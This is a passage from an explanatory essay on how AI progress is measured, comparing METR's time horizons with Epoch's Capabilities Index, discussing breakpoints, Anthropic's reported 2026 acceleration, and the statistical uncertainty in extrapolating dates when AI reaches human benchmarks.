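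METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains where the times come from. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

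$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon and $\beta = 0.7$ would succeed on 50% of two-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. This is the same curve that Epoch uses, except that METR gets the difficulty of a task from people and Epoch infers it from the models' own scores.

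The 50% figure covers tasks with very different success rates. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
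| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

All but the last of these rounded values come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and a warning that its tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 was already 5 to 66 hours. To find where a model's success rate drops to half, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it had acknowledged in January, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), that few were left. The measure was designed to remain useful after other benchmarks saturated, but it reached its own ceiling in 14 months.

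Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, thinks the ceiling is partly a result of the low success threshold. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he notes that the same tasks leave plenty of room if one requires 80% success, and more at 95%. He is right about 80%, and METR also publishes that series, which is lower but rises at a similar rate. At 99%, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

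METR extended the range in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of the new evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. METR also tested models on more open-ended work. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

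Human completion times are harder to measure for longer tasks. Timing three professionals on a month-long task would take three months of skilled work, so METR has to rely more on estimates of human time for the tasks where it needs the most precision.

### Equal steps and equal gains

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that neither ECI nor the time horizon can support this kind of claim.

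In ECI, the S-shaped curve determines the size of the steps, and Ho and colleagues chose that curve for convenience. They also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about equally well (an $R^2$ of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve). The two give different distances between scores. On one benchmark with slope 1, a model that goes from 50% to 73% gains 1 unit on the S-curve, and one that goes from 73% to 96% gains about 2.2. On the straight line the two gains are equal.

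Lewis considers this a fairly small problem, since a different curve wouldn't change the chart's broad shape. The assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted and stretched, is more serious. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks became better at telling similar models apart, scores on each new benchmark would still climb quickly. Only the assumed shape makes it possible to tell that the tests have changed and the models haven't sped up. Without it, the data are enough to rank the models but not to measure the gaps between them. Benchmark designers do try to separate the current best models, so tests and models tend to change together.

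Equal increases in time horizon are not equal gains in ability, even though minutes seem a safer measure because they are real units. Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, a horizon of 719. If ability were proportional to minutes, that one version update would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

Counting doublings avoids this absurd result, which is one reason to plot horizons on a logarithmic scale. Lewis suggests that the growth may be exponential because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a problem gets harder for them. A steady gain in the difficulty a model can handle would then show up as exponential growth in human time. In METR's data, each additional 6% of the total task score corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. A chart of raw scores therefore looks roughly like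 the logarithmic chart of horizons, and whether progress looks steady or exponential depends largely on the axis used.

Someone interested in economic value could reasonably reply that employers pay by the hour, and that a model that can do a two-day job is worth far more than one that can only do a two-hour job. Lewis accepts that time is a better measure of usefulness than of intelligence.

Doublings of the time horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. The analysis found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs at a nearly constant rate. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.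 A model that improved steadily would seem to advance quickly through the shorter tasks and then slow down. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did.

ECI and the time horizon agree closely. Ho and colleagues found that ECI-style capability explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while individual benchmarks explain a median of 62%. Their conversion formula gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 about 3 hours, close to the values in the table. When Epoch launched ECI, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. Lewis doubts that the two series count as independent confirmations, because both methods fit the same kind of curve and both join easy older tests to harder ones that separate models more sharply. Any kink where the tests join could therefore appear in both series.

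The problem with units affects forecasts from a yearly chart more than its record of past results. Stretching the axis doesn't change the fact that a model has already scored above a human mark. But an extrapolated crossing date depends on how far away the mark is, so stretching the axis moves the date.

### Whether one number is enough

Some benchmarks don't fit ECI's single scale. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing real software. On GeoBench, which tests working out where a picture was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that two patterns explain most of the variation in scores. One is roughly what ECI measures. The other, which he called "Claudiness", is strong coding combined with weaker vision and mathematics, and is common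 among Claude models.

A single number loses fairly little information when used to compare general-purpose models. It loses much more when used to compare a particular skill, so Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 might do as well on mathematics as one would expect from a model at 160. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being excellent in its field. Such a model could have large effects in the world that a chart of ECI scores would barely reflect.

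The mix of benchmarks can also change what the scale measures. If designers add many hard coding tests, "general capability" at the top of the range will depend more on coding. The weighting is partly arbitrary because Ho and colleagues fit whole-benchmark averages, so splitting a benchmark in half would double its influence without adding information.

### What revisions do to the scale

A series that runs for decades has to remain usable when its tests change. In January 2026, METR added long tasks and removed some flawed ones. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, the new version made estimated progress much faster.

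Costa (2026) measured the effect in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of public data that Costa had found inadequate for forecasting AI milestones. Seven systems had horizons from both the old and the new METR tasks. If the new version had only made every task look longer by the same percentage, a plot of new horizons against old ones on logarithmic axes would have a slope of 1. Costa estimated a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a tenfold rise on the old scale becomes a sixteenfold rise on the new one, and a doubling time of 7 months becomes 5.8 months, without any change in the models.

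Costa calculates that a comparison of seven systems can reliably detect only distortions of about 25%, and that detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 systems. Nobody designed the overlap for this purpose, but METR could plan the next one by choosing old models from across the range and running them on both versions.

The result of Costa's other comparison depends heavily on the choice of scale. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MMLU-Pro is its harder successor. Across six models that took both, the slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 0.976 on the scale that goes with the S-shaped curve, 1.312 in plain percentages and 1.984 in logarithms. Depending on the scale, an analyst could report that the new test roughly preserved the spacing between models or nearly doubled it.

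For ECI, Epoch instead refits all the data together whenever new results come in, so old models' scores change even if nobody has retested them. Anyone keeping a yearly chart would have to redraw the whole line each year rather than add a point. The changes seem small, at least over the short run. When Ho and colleagues dropped random groups of benchmarks in 100 trials, the frontier's average gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of them.

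The series also covers less time than it appears to, because Ho and colleagues had only a handful of models from before 2023 and left them out of the main analysis. A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, the launch announcement, objected that the index should include older models and their benchmarks, since linking it to past results is the best evidence that it can be linked to future ones. But neither ECI nor the time horizon could extend back to 2010, because the programs of that time couldn't have attempted any of these tests.

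Costa's audit found two further gaps in the public record, both of which matter to anyone who treats the time horizon as well-established evidence:

- Of 62 selected systems, only seven have both a METR horizon and an estimate of training computation. Companies rarely disclose computation for closed models, and METR's horizons in the sample cover only closed models. With seven systems, one can't tell whether longer horizons came from more computing power or from something else.
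- Of 71 quantitative results, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's current set of tasks. If those tasks are unrepresentative, all 52 results are wrong in the same way.

Costa chose the systems by hand, so the percentages describe this sample, not all published evaluations. They also reflect well on METR in one respect, because few other groups have measured so many models the same way for so long.

### Looking for a human mark

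Neither ECI nor the time horizon defines a human level. ECI compares models with one another, and Epoch anchors its scale to two models. The time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, but a horizon of eight hours doesn't mark human level, because people do tasks of every length.

If we treat the people METR timed as another test-taker, their horizon is about 1.5 hours, according to Lewis. By that standard, models passed human level in 2025, between o1 and GPT-5. Few people would accept this as the crossing McCluskey had in mind, and Lewis warns against concluding that a model with ten times this horizon is ten times as good as a software engineer.

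The result depends heavily on whose completion times are used. METR's contractors are skilled, with about five years of experience on average, but they start each task without prior context, as a new employee or freelancer would. On tasks taken from the maintenance of METR's own code, METR's staff were about ten times faster than the contractors. Using staff times would shrink every horizon on that kind of work tenfold, which is equivalent to 13 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people is very small and drawn from METR's professional circle.

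Researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab have tried to place people on the ECI scale directly. Their 2026 post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* treats nine groups, from the average person to committees of experts, as extra test-takers. A single scale didn't fit all the results, because most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. To keep one scale, the researchers had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which removes much of the evidence in people's favour.

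They then gave every test-taker four abilities instead of one. At the end of August 2026, the results were different on each:

- On scientific knowledge, the best models were above every human group. The best GPQA score was 94.6%, against 81.2% for experts. The researchers think this reflects breadth of recall more than skill at doing science.
- On long practical tasks, the best models were about level with a skilled generalist.
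- On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts.
- On older question-answering tests, people were ahead, but only because nobody had run these tests on recent models.

These placements rest on thin data. Scores fill only 6% of the grid, and the fit didn't stabilize until the researchers added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs gave a second answer, in which the best models were still below the average person on puzzles and close to passing every human group on long practical tasks. The models' position on puzzles has probably changed since, given GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September.

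## Has progress been steady?

McCluskey's chart was supposed to show whether AI researchers had been making steady progress, and the two longest series show that they haven't. The best ECI score has risen about twice as fast since the spring of 2024 as it did before, and progress in Anthropic's models appears to have sped up again since late 2025. The second speed-up is less certain, and it looks smaller for the field as a whole than for Anthropic.

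### Steady on which scale

Progress is steady if the scores fall along a straight line on a stated scale. For time horizons that scale is usually logarithmic, so steady progress means a constant doubling time. This is close to what a straight line means on ECI. Ho and colleagues found that a model of capability $C$ has a time horizon of roughly $e^{3.69C-4.58}$ minutes. If capability rises by $r$ units a year, the horizon therefore doubles every

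$$\frac{12\ln 2}{3.69\,r}\ \text{months},$$

which is about four months at the frontier's average rate of 0.55 units a year. An acceleration on ECI corresponds to a shrinking doubling time.

### The break in April 2024

To look for a change of pace, one can fit a line that bends once:

$$C(t) = a + bt + d\,\max(0,\,t-\tau).$$

The slope is $b$ before the breakpoint $\tau$ and $b+d$ after it. A computer tries many dates for $\tau$ and keeps the one that fits the data best.

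Ho and colleagues found a breakpoint in April 2024, when the frontier's slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of about 1.95. By the formula above, this would cut the doubling time of the horizon from 6.4 months to 3.3. Epoch AI reports that growth in ECI sped up by 90% in the same month, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Breakpoints are easy to find even when the pace of progress hasn't changed. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data. It detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months at moderate noise, but it also reported a change in 38% of cases on average when the pace was constant. These false positives occur because the method selects whichever date makes the noise look most like a bend, and because few models set records.

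With a false alarm rate this high, an early alarm is weak evidence that the pace has changed. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the pace has just doubled, and the method never misses a doubling. In 100 such cases, it would raise 25 correct alarms and about 28 false ones. The April 2024 break has better support because the frontier stayed on the steeper line for another year and a half.

Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, but the break comes five months before OpenAI released its first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The shape of the fitted line could explain this gap. If scores jump by $J$ and then continue at the steeper slope, a line that has to stay connected will start to bend up to $J/d$ years before the jump, where $d$ is the increase in slope. Here $d$ is 0.337, so a jump of 0.14 units or slightly more would account for the five months. A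 jump of that size is roughly an eighth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The contrast is also partly due to a slow year before the break. In Epoch AI's scores, GPT-4 reached 125.8 in March 2023, up 7 points from GPT-3.5 a year earlier. GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.3 in April 2024, so the top score had risen only 1.5 points in 13 months. Any trend line fitted through that period makes later progress look faster by comparison.

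### Eight curves on four measures

The most careful study of the question so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which came out in April. It covers four measures:

- ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5.
- The logarithm of METR's time horizon.
- A mathematics index, calculated from models' answers to individual questions on several tests, from school competition problems to FrontierMath.
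- An index of results on WeirdML V2, where a model has to write working machine learning code in at most five attempts and without outside tools.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, which differ in what they imply about the pace.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a+bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | One constant pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
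| Broken line | Straight, with at most one breakpoint | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Becomes infinite at the date $t_0$ |

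A flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler one that it includes, as a quadratic includes a straight line (when $c=0$). Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted the scores of later models. For ECI, it first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later ones. It then repeated the process, adding one model to the data each time. It judged the curves mainly by their typical error over the next six months.

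More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One used only models that set a record, and another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every day a score, either by carrying the latest record forward or by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. The broad conclusions were the same all four ways.

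Progress on ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023. The reasoning split, which fits separate trends to reasoning models and other models, predicted best across the three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. But several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise growth rate. Their forecasts differ much more. The reasoning split implies steady progress at a higher rate since 2024, while a quadratic or exponential curve implies that progress gets faster every year.

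The split also explains past progress better than it could have predicted it, because the second line is fitted to reasoning models, and there were none before September 2024.

Stretching the axis can straighten any rising curve, so a bend in a single line may reflect the scale more than the models. The split between reasoning models and other models avoids this problem, because stretching the axis can't change which group covers the same range of scores in less time. According to Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's reasoning models went from 135 to 142 between September and December 2024. The best models without reasoning went from 137 (GPT-4.5) to 140 (Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot) between February and July 2025. The reasoning models covered that whole range and more in less time, but the individual scores are uncertain by several points, so this comparison is only suggestive.

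### Why WeirdML showed no acceleration

A single straight line was the best predictor on WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers' recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a break in the trend.

The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately worked on both, and a computer can check the answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Benchmark designers also like tasks that a computer can check. This is a problem for Legg's idea of a test that a machine can score, because the tasks that are easiest to score automatically are also the easiest to train on. A chart of these tasks will probably show faster progress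 than a chart of work that needs a human judge.

Automatic checking can't be the whole explanation, since a computer scores WeirdML too. If Epoch AI is right about the cause, the test's conditions matter as well as its subject. The three accelerations also aren't independent, because FrontierMath results go into both ECI and the mathematics index, and ECI tracks the time horizon closely.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the models after it

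Time horizons are of little help in measuring progress in 2026, because in the spring the leading models reached the top of the range METR can measure. The January revision of METR's tasks had also shortened the measured doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. According to METR, this was because the revision raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%.

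Most of the evidence on the pace in 2026 therefore comes from AECI, Anthropic's own index. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It shares few results with the public index, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic's best models gained about 13.6 AECI points a year up to Opus 4.6, based on a line fitted to eight models. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, scored only 1.0 point above the line.

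One outlier can make the estimated acceleration depend heavily on where the breakpoint is placed. When Anthropic put the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the growth rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the breakpoint one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The second estimate depends on a two-month gap between two models. If Anthropic had finished Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, the new growth rate would have been roughly half as high.

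Opus 4.7 was back on the old trend line, which suggested that Mythos Preview was a one-off, perhaps because it reportedly belonged to a new, larger class of model. But Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's best model, and a company's best models can start improving faster while its smaller models improve at the same rate as before. Opus 4.7 also came out too soon after Mythos Preview to have benefited much from it.

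The models since then make a single jump less likely. A jump would have kept Anthropic's best model about 6 points above the old line, while a faster pace would widen the gap. The scores Kaplan published in December allow a rough check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 in February 2025, and at 13.6 points a year a model from November 2026 should score about 164. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 179. The gap has grown from 6 points to about 15 in seven months, and Anthropic's unreleased November model scored another 7 points higher. A second jump would also fit these numbers, and refits of the index may have moved them by a point or two.

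### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company was speeding up and whether AI was the reason. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes scores for unreleased models, training computation, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

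In an assessment published on 5 November, METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Globaia, a site that charts AI trends, puts the growth at about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 after. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress over the past year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

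METR's overall judgement was less precise than the statistical estimate. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's text, lists reasons why the estimate could be wrong. It could be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates had risen again very recently, or because AECI has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

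Estimates of the acceleration depend on which models are included. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, thinks one could still have argued from released models alone that progress jumped at Mythos Preview and otherwise kept the same pace. Including unreleased models can also distort the trend through their dates. If a chart dates older models by their release and the newest by the end of their training, the newest points appear too early and the last stretch looks too steep. At 29 points a year, a two-month difference amounts to about 5 points.

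### Anthropic or the whole field

When METR added other companies' models to the AECI data, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. According to Globaia, METR interprets the drop in two ways. If Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025 and has been catching up, 1.4 is more accurate. If other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, those models' scores were too high, and 1.4 understates the acceleration.

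The public ECI allows a rough comparison of the two. The table uses Epoch AI's December 2025 scores for the earlier models and the score of 174 that Globaia gives for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Rates are in points per year.

| | Mid-2024 to November 2025 | November 2025 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model of any company | 15 | 20 |
| Best Anthropic model | 14 | 24 |

Anthropic's progress sped up by about 70% and the frontier's by about 40%. In November 2025 Anthropic's best model was 4 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and a year later Anthropic had the lead. This supports the catching-up explanation, though each rate comes from only two models and Epoch AI's refits can shift older scores by a few points. The result also depends on the end date. The record in June 2026 was 161, only 7 points above the previous November's, so the same calculation in June would have found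 no acceleration.

A chart of the best program each year can get steeper even if every company improves at a constant rate. Suppose one company leads but improves slowly, while another starts lower and improves fast. The chart follows the first company until the second overtakes it, and then it gets steeper. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out a similar effect in total revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing by a factor of three to four a year and Anthropic's by a factor of ten. The leading companies' combined annual growth factor rose from 3.2 in 2024 to 4.7 in 2025 and an annualised 8 in early 2026, largely because Anthropic's share grew.

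Catching up doesn't explain everything that happened in 2026. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall much faster that year, and that measure doesn't involve reinforcement learning or tasks with checkable answers.

### A new pace or a continuing acceleration

If the acceleration is real, its cause affects whether it will last. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused Anthropic's speedup. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if the 80% estimate is right, the use of AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

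The direct evidence for that share is thin. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said publishing the causes would help others go faster.

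AI help could have raised the pace once, or it could keep raising it through a feedback loop, in which it produces better models that help more. A year of scores isn't enough to tell which is happening. Globaia cites three writers at the publication Scheme who think a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop does. They also consider that a single larger training run may have caused the jump, and that the real speed-up may be only 1.2 to 1.5 times. If the present pace holds, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate. In the forecasting model used by Lifland and colleagues, a feedback loop would bring four to five years of progress instead.

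## Estimating a crossing date from few data points

The 2026 scores fit a one-time change of pace and a steadily rising pace about equally well, but the two give different dates for reaching any given human score. A linear trend $a+bt$ reaches a human baseline of $h$ at $T=(h-a)/b$.

With only a few yearly scores, both the slope $b$ and the assumption that the trend is linear are uncertain. The uncertainty about linearity is often much larger, and ordinary error bars don't include it.

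### Five scores and a straight line

An invented test has no maximum score, and smart humans get 100 on it. In years 0 to 4 the best program scores 20, 26, 29, 37 and 40. The least-squares line, $20.2 + 5.1t$, fits very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, and reaches 100 at $t = 79.8/5.1$, or year 15.6.

The scores miss this line by up to 1.5 points, which is enough to give the slope a 95% interval of 3.8 to 6.4 points a year. Whatever its slope, the fitted line passes through the average of the data, 30.4 points at year 2. Climbing the remaining 69.6 points from there takes just under 11 years at the steepest slope in the interval and just over 18 at the shallowest. The interval for the date is asymmetric, although the slope's is symmetric, because we divide by the slope. The steepest slope brings the crossing forward by less than three years, while the equally plausible shallowest slope delays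 it by nearly five.

Fieller's method, the standard way to get an interval for a ratio, also allows for error in the height of the line. It keeps every year $x$ in which the line could plausibly be at $h$:

$$(a+bx-h)^2 \le q^2 s^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x-\bar t)^2}{S}\right).$$

Here $n=5$ is the number of scores, $\bar t=2$ is the average year, and $S=10$ is the sum of the years' squared distances from that average. The estimated noise variance is $s^2=1.7$, and $q=3.18$ is the multiplier for a 95% interval with five scores. The interval runs from about year 12.8 to year 20.4.

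The same calculation after three and four years shows how quickly the interval opens up when points are missing.

| Scores used | Crossing date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First three | 17.7 | 5.8 to never |
| First four | 14.8 | 10.3 to 29.1 |
| All five | 15.6 | 12.8 to 20.4 |

After three years, the data were still compatible with a slope of zero, so the interval for the crossing date had no upper limit. The best estimate was already only two years from the final one, but nobody could have known that at the time.

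### The same scores with other curves

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the same five scores gives an exponential that grows by 19% a year, has an $R^2$ of 0.97, and reaches 100 at year 9.0. An S-curve with a ceiling of 60 also fits the scores, but it never reaches 100.

The sums of squared errors are about 5.1 for the line, 9.1 for the exponential and 4.9 for the S-curve. These differences are too small to choose between the curves with five noisy scores, especially as the exponential was fitted by minimising errors in the logarithms of the scores rather than in the scores themselves. A high $R^2$ doesn't help either, since almost any rising curve will have one when the data rise steadily.

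Fieller's method gives the exponential an interval of 7.3 to 12.3, which doesn't overlap with the line's interval of 12.8 to 20.4. Each interval is correct if its curve is the true one. Someone who reports only the line's interval, with 95% confidence, has assumed a straight line and left out the uncertainty about that assumption.

Waiting a year would hardly help to choose between the curves. For year 5 the line predicts about 46, the exponential 50 and the S-curve 45, and a single noisy score could easily fit all three. By year 8 the predictions are 61, 84 and 54, which are easier to distinguish, but a forecast would have been most useful before then.

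The ceiling of 60 was an arbitrary choice, and the result depends on it. An S-curve with a ceiling of 200 has a squared error of about 7.8 and crosses the human mark at year 10.6. So even if progress is certain to level off eventually, we can't tell from these scores whether it will do so before or after reaching the human mark.

The same thing happens with real data. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post from early 2026, describes four curves for models' ability over time that fit METR's task results up to GPT-5.2 about equally well. The table gives the dates, with 95% intervals, when each curve's 50% time horizon reaches a month and 125 years of human work.

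| Ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth in the horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

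The three curves that cross the marks give dates spanning 10 months for the nearer mark and more than two and a half years for the further one. The intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times for the tasks as exact. A fifth curve becomes infinite at some date, but the estimate of that date hardly moved from the initial assumption, so the fit gave no information about it.

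### Errors in the newest scores

A score's effect on the crossing date depends on its position in the series. In the invented example, if the last score should have been 38 instead of 40, the crossing date moves from 15.6 to 16.9. The same two-point error in the middle score moves the date by only about 0.1 years, because the middle score has no effect on the slope.

On METR's chart, the newest points are also the least certain. In a March research note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. Other choices mattered most for Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, with a horizon of 12 hours:

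- Without the tasks that are publicly available, its horizon fell to about 7 hours. Nearly all of the drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks, on which the model had done very well.
- When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell to 9 hours. Better results gave a lower score because a few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve too shallow, which pushed its halfway point out.
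- Correcting for errors in the human times might lower the horizons of the leading models by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to 60%.

The last of these adds bias as well as noise. In any set of noisy estimates, the largest ones tend to be too large, so the tasks that seem longest are probably shorter than they look. This raises the newest horizons more than the old ones and makes the trend too steep. METR most needs human timings for the longest tasks, but it reports that people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January version, and that the other times are estimates.

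An error that changes every task's time by the same factor matters much less, because it leaves the doubling time as it was.

### Which models count as points

A chart of the best model each year uses only models that set a record, and records are a biased sample. Suppose ten equally good models come out one after another, and luck moves each score by about 3 points (one standard deviation). On average, the first model will get its true score, but the record after all ten will be about 4.6 points higher, so the chart will show progress when there was none. This bias matters little when real gains are large compared with the noise, as they were on METR's chart between 2019 and 2025, but it can matter a lot over a single year.

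Using all the models creates a different problem, because many are variants of one another. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects AI capabilities to the end of 2030 using an exponential trend based on the ten models in METR's data with "gpt" in their names. Five of those are versions of GPT-4. If the errors of five related models have a correlation of 0.8, their average is about as reliable as the average of 1.2 independent models. A standard regression would treat them as five independent models and give an interval that is too narrow.

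Unrelated models also share errors when they take the same test. Costa calculated that the results in the audit of public data were as concentrated as if they had come from fewer than two equally used sources. However, METR (2026) explained in a January note on the limits of the time horizon that shared errors make comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the separate error bars suggest.

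Release dates are also unevenly spaced. Of the 15 record-setting models on METR's chart up to November 2025, ten came out in the last 18 months or so and only three before 2023. The few early points strongly influence a line fitted to logarithms. GPT-2 and its 2020 successor account for about two-thirds of $S$, the spread in dates that determines how precisely one can estimate the slope. These two models largely determine the forecast even if progress in 2019 had different causes from progress in 2025.

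Leaving out the earlier data points changes the result a great deal. On METR's original tasks, the horizon doubled every 196 days measured from 2019, every 165 days from 2023, and every 109 days from 2024. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had a horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is nearly six doublings more. A model would reach that horizon 3.1 years later at the 2019 rate, or 1.7 years later at the 2024 rate. Starting later gives a better picture of the current pace but leaves fewer points to measure it with.

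### Scores that have a maximum

Most benchmarks report scores as percentages, which cannot keep rising in a straight line. On a straight line, a score that rose from 80% to 90% in one year would reach 110% two years later. The curve has to flatten as it approaches 100%, and a human baseline of about 95% is in the flattening part. Extending a line from the steep middle of the curve will therefore give a crossing date that is too early.

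Ho and colleagues point out that errors in a benchmark may also keep the real maximum below 100%, and that guessing alone gets 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. If 6% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model gets about 94%. It could then fall short of a 95% human baseline set by people who made the same mistakes as the answer key.

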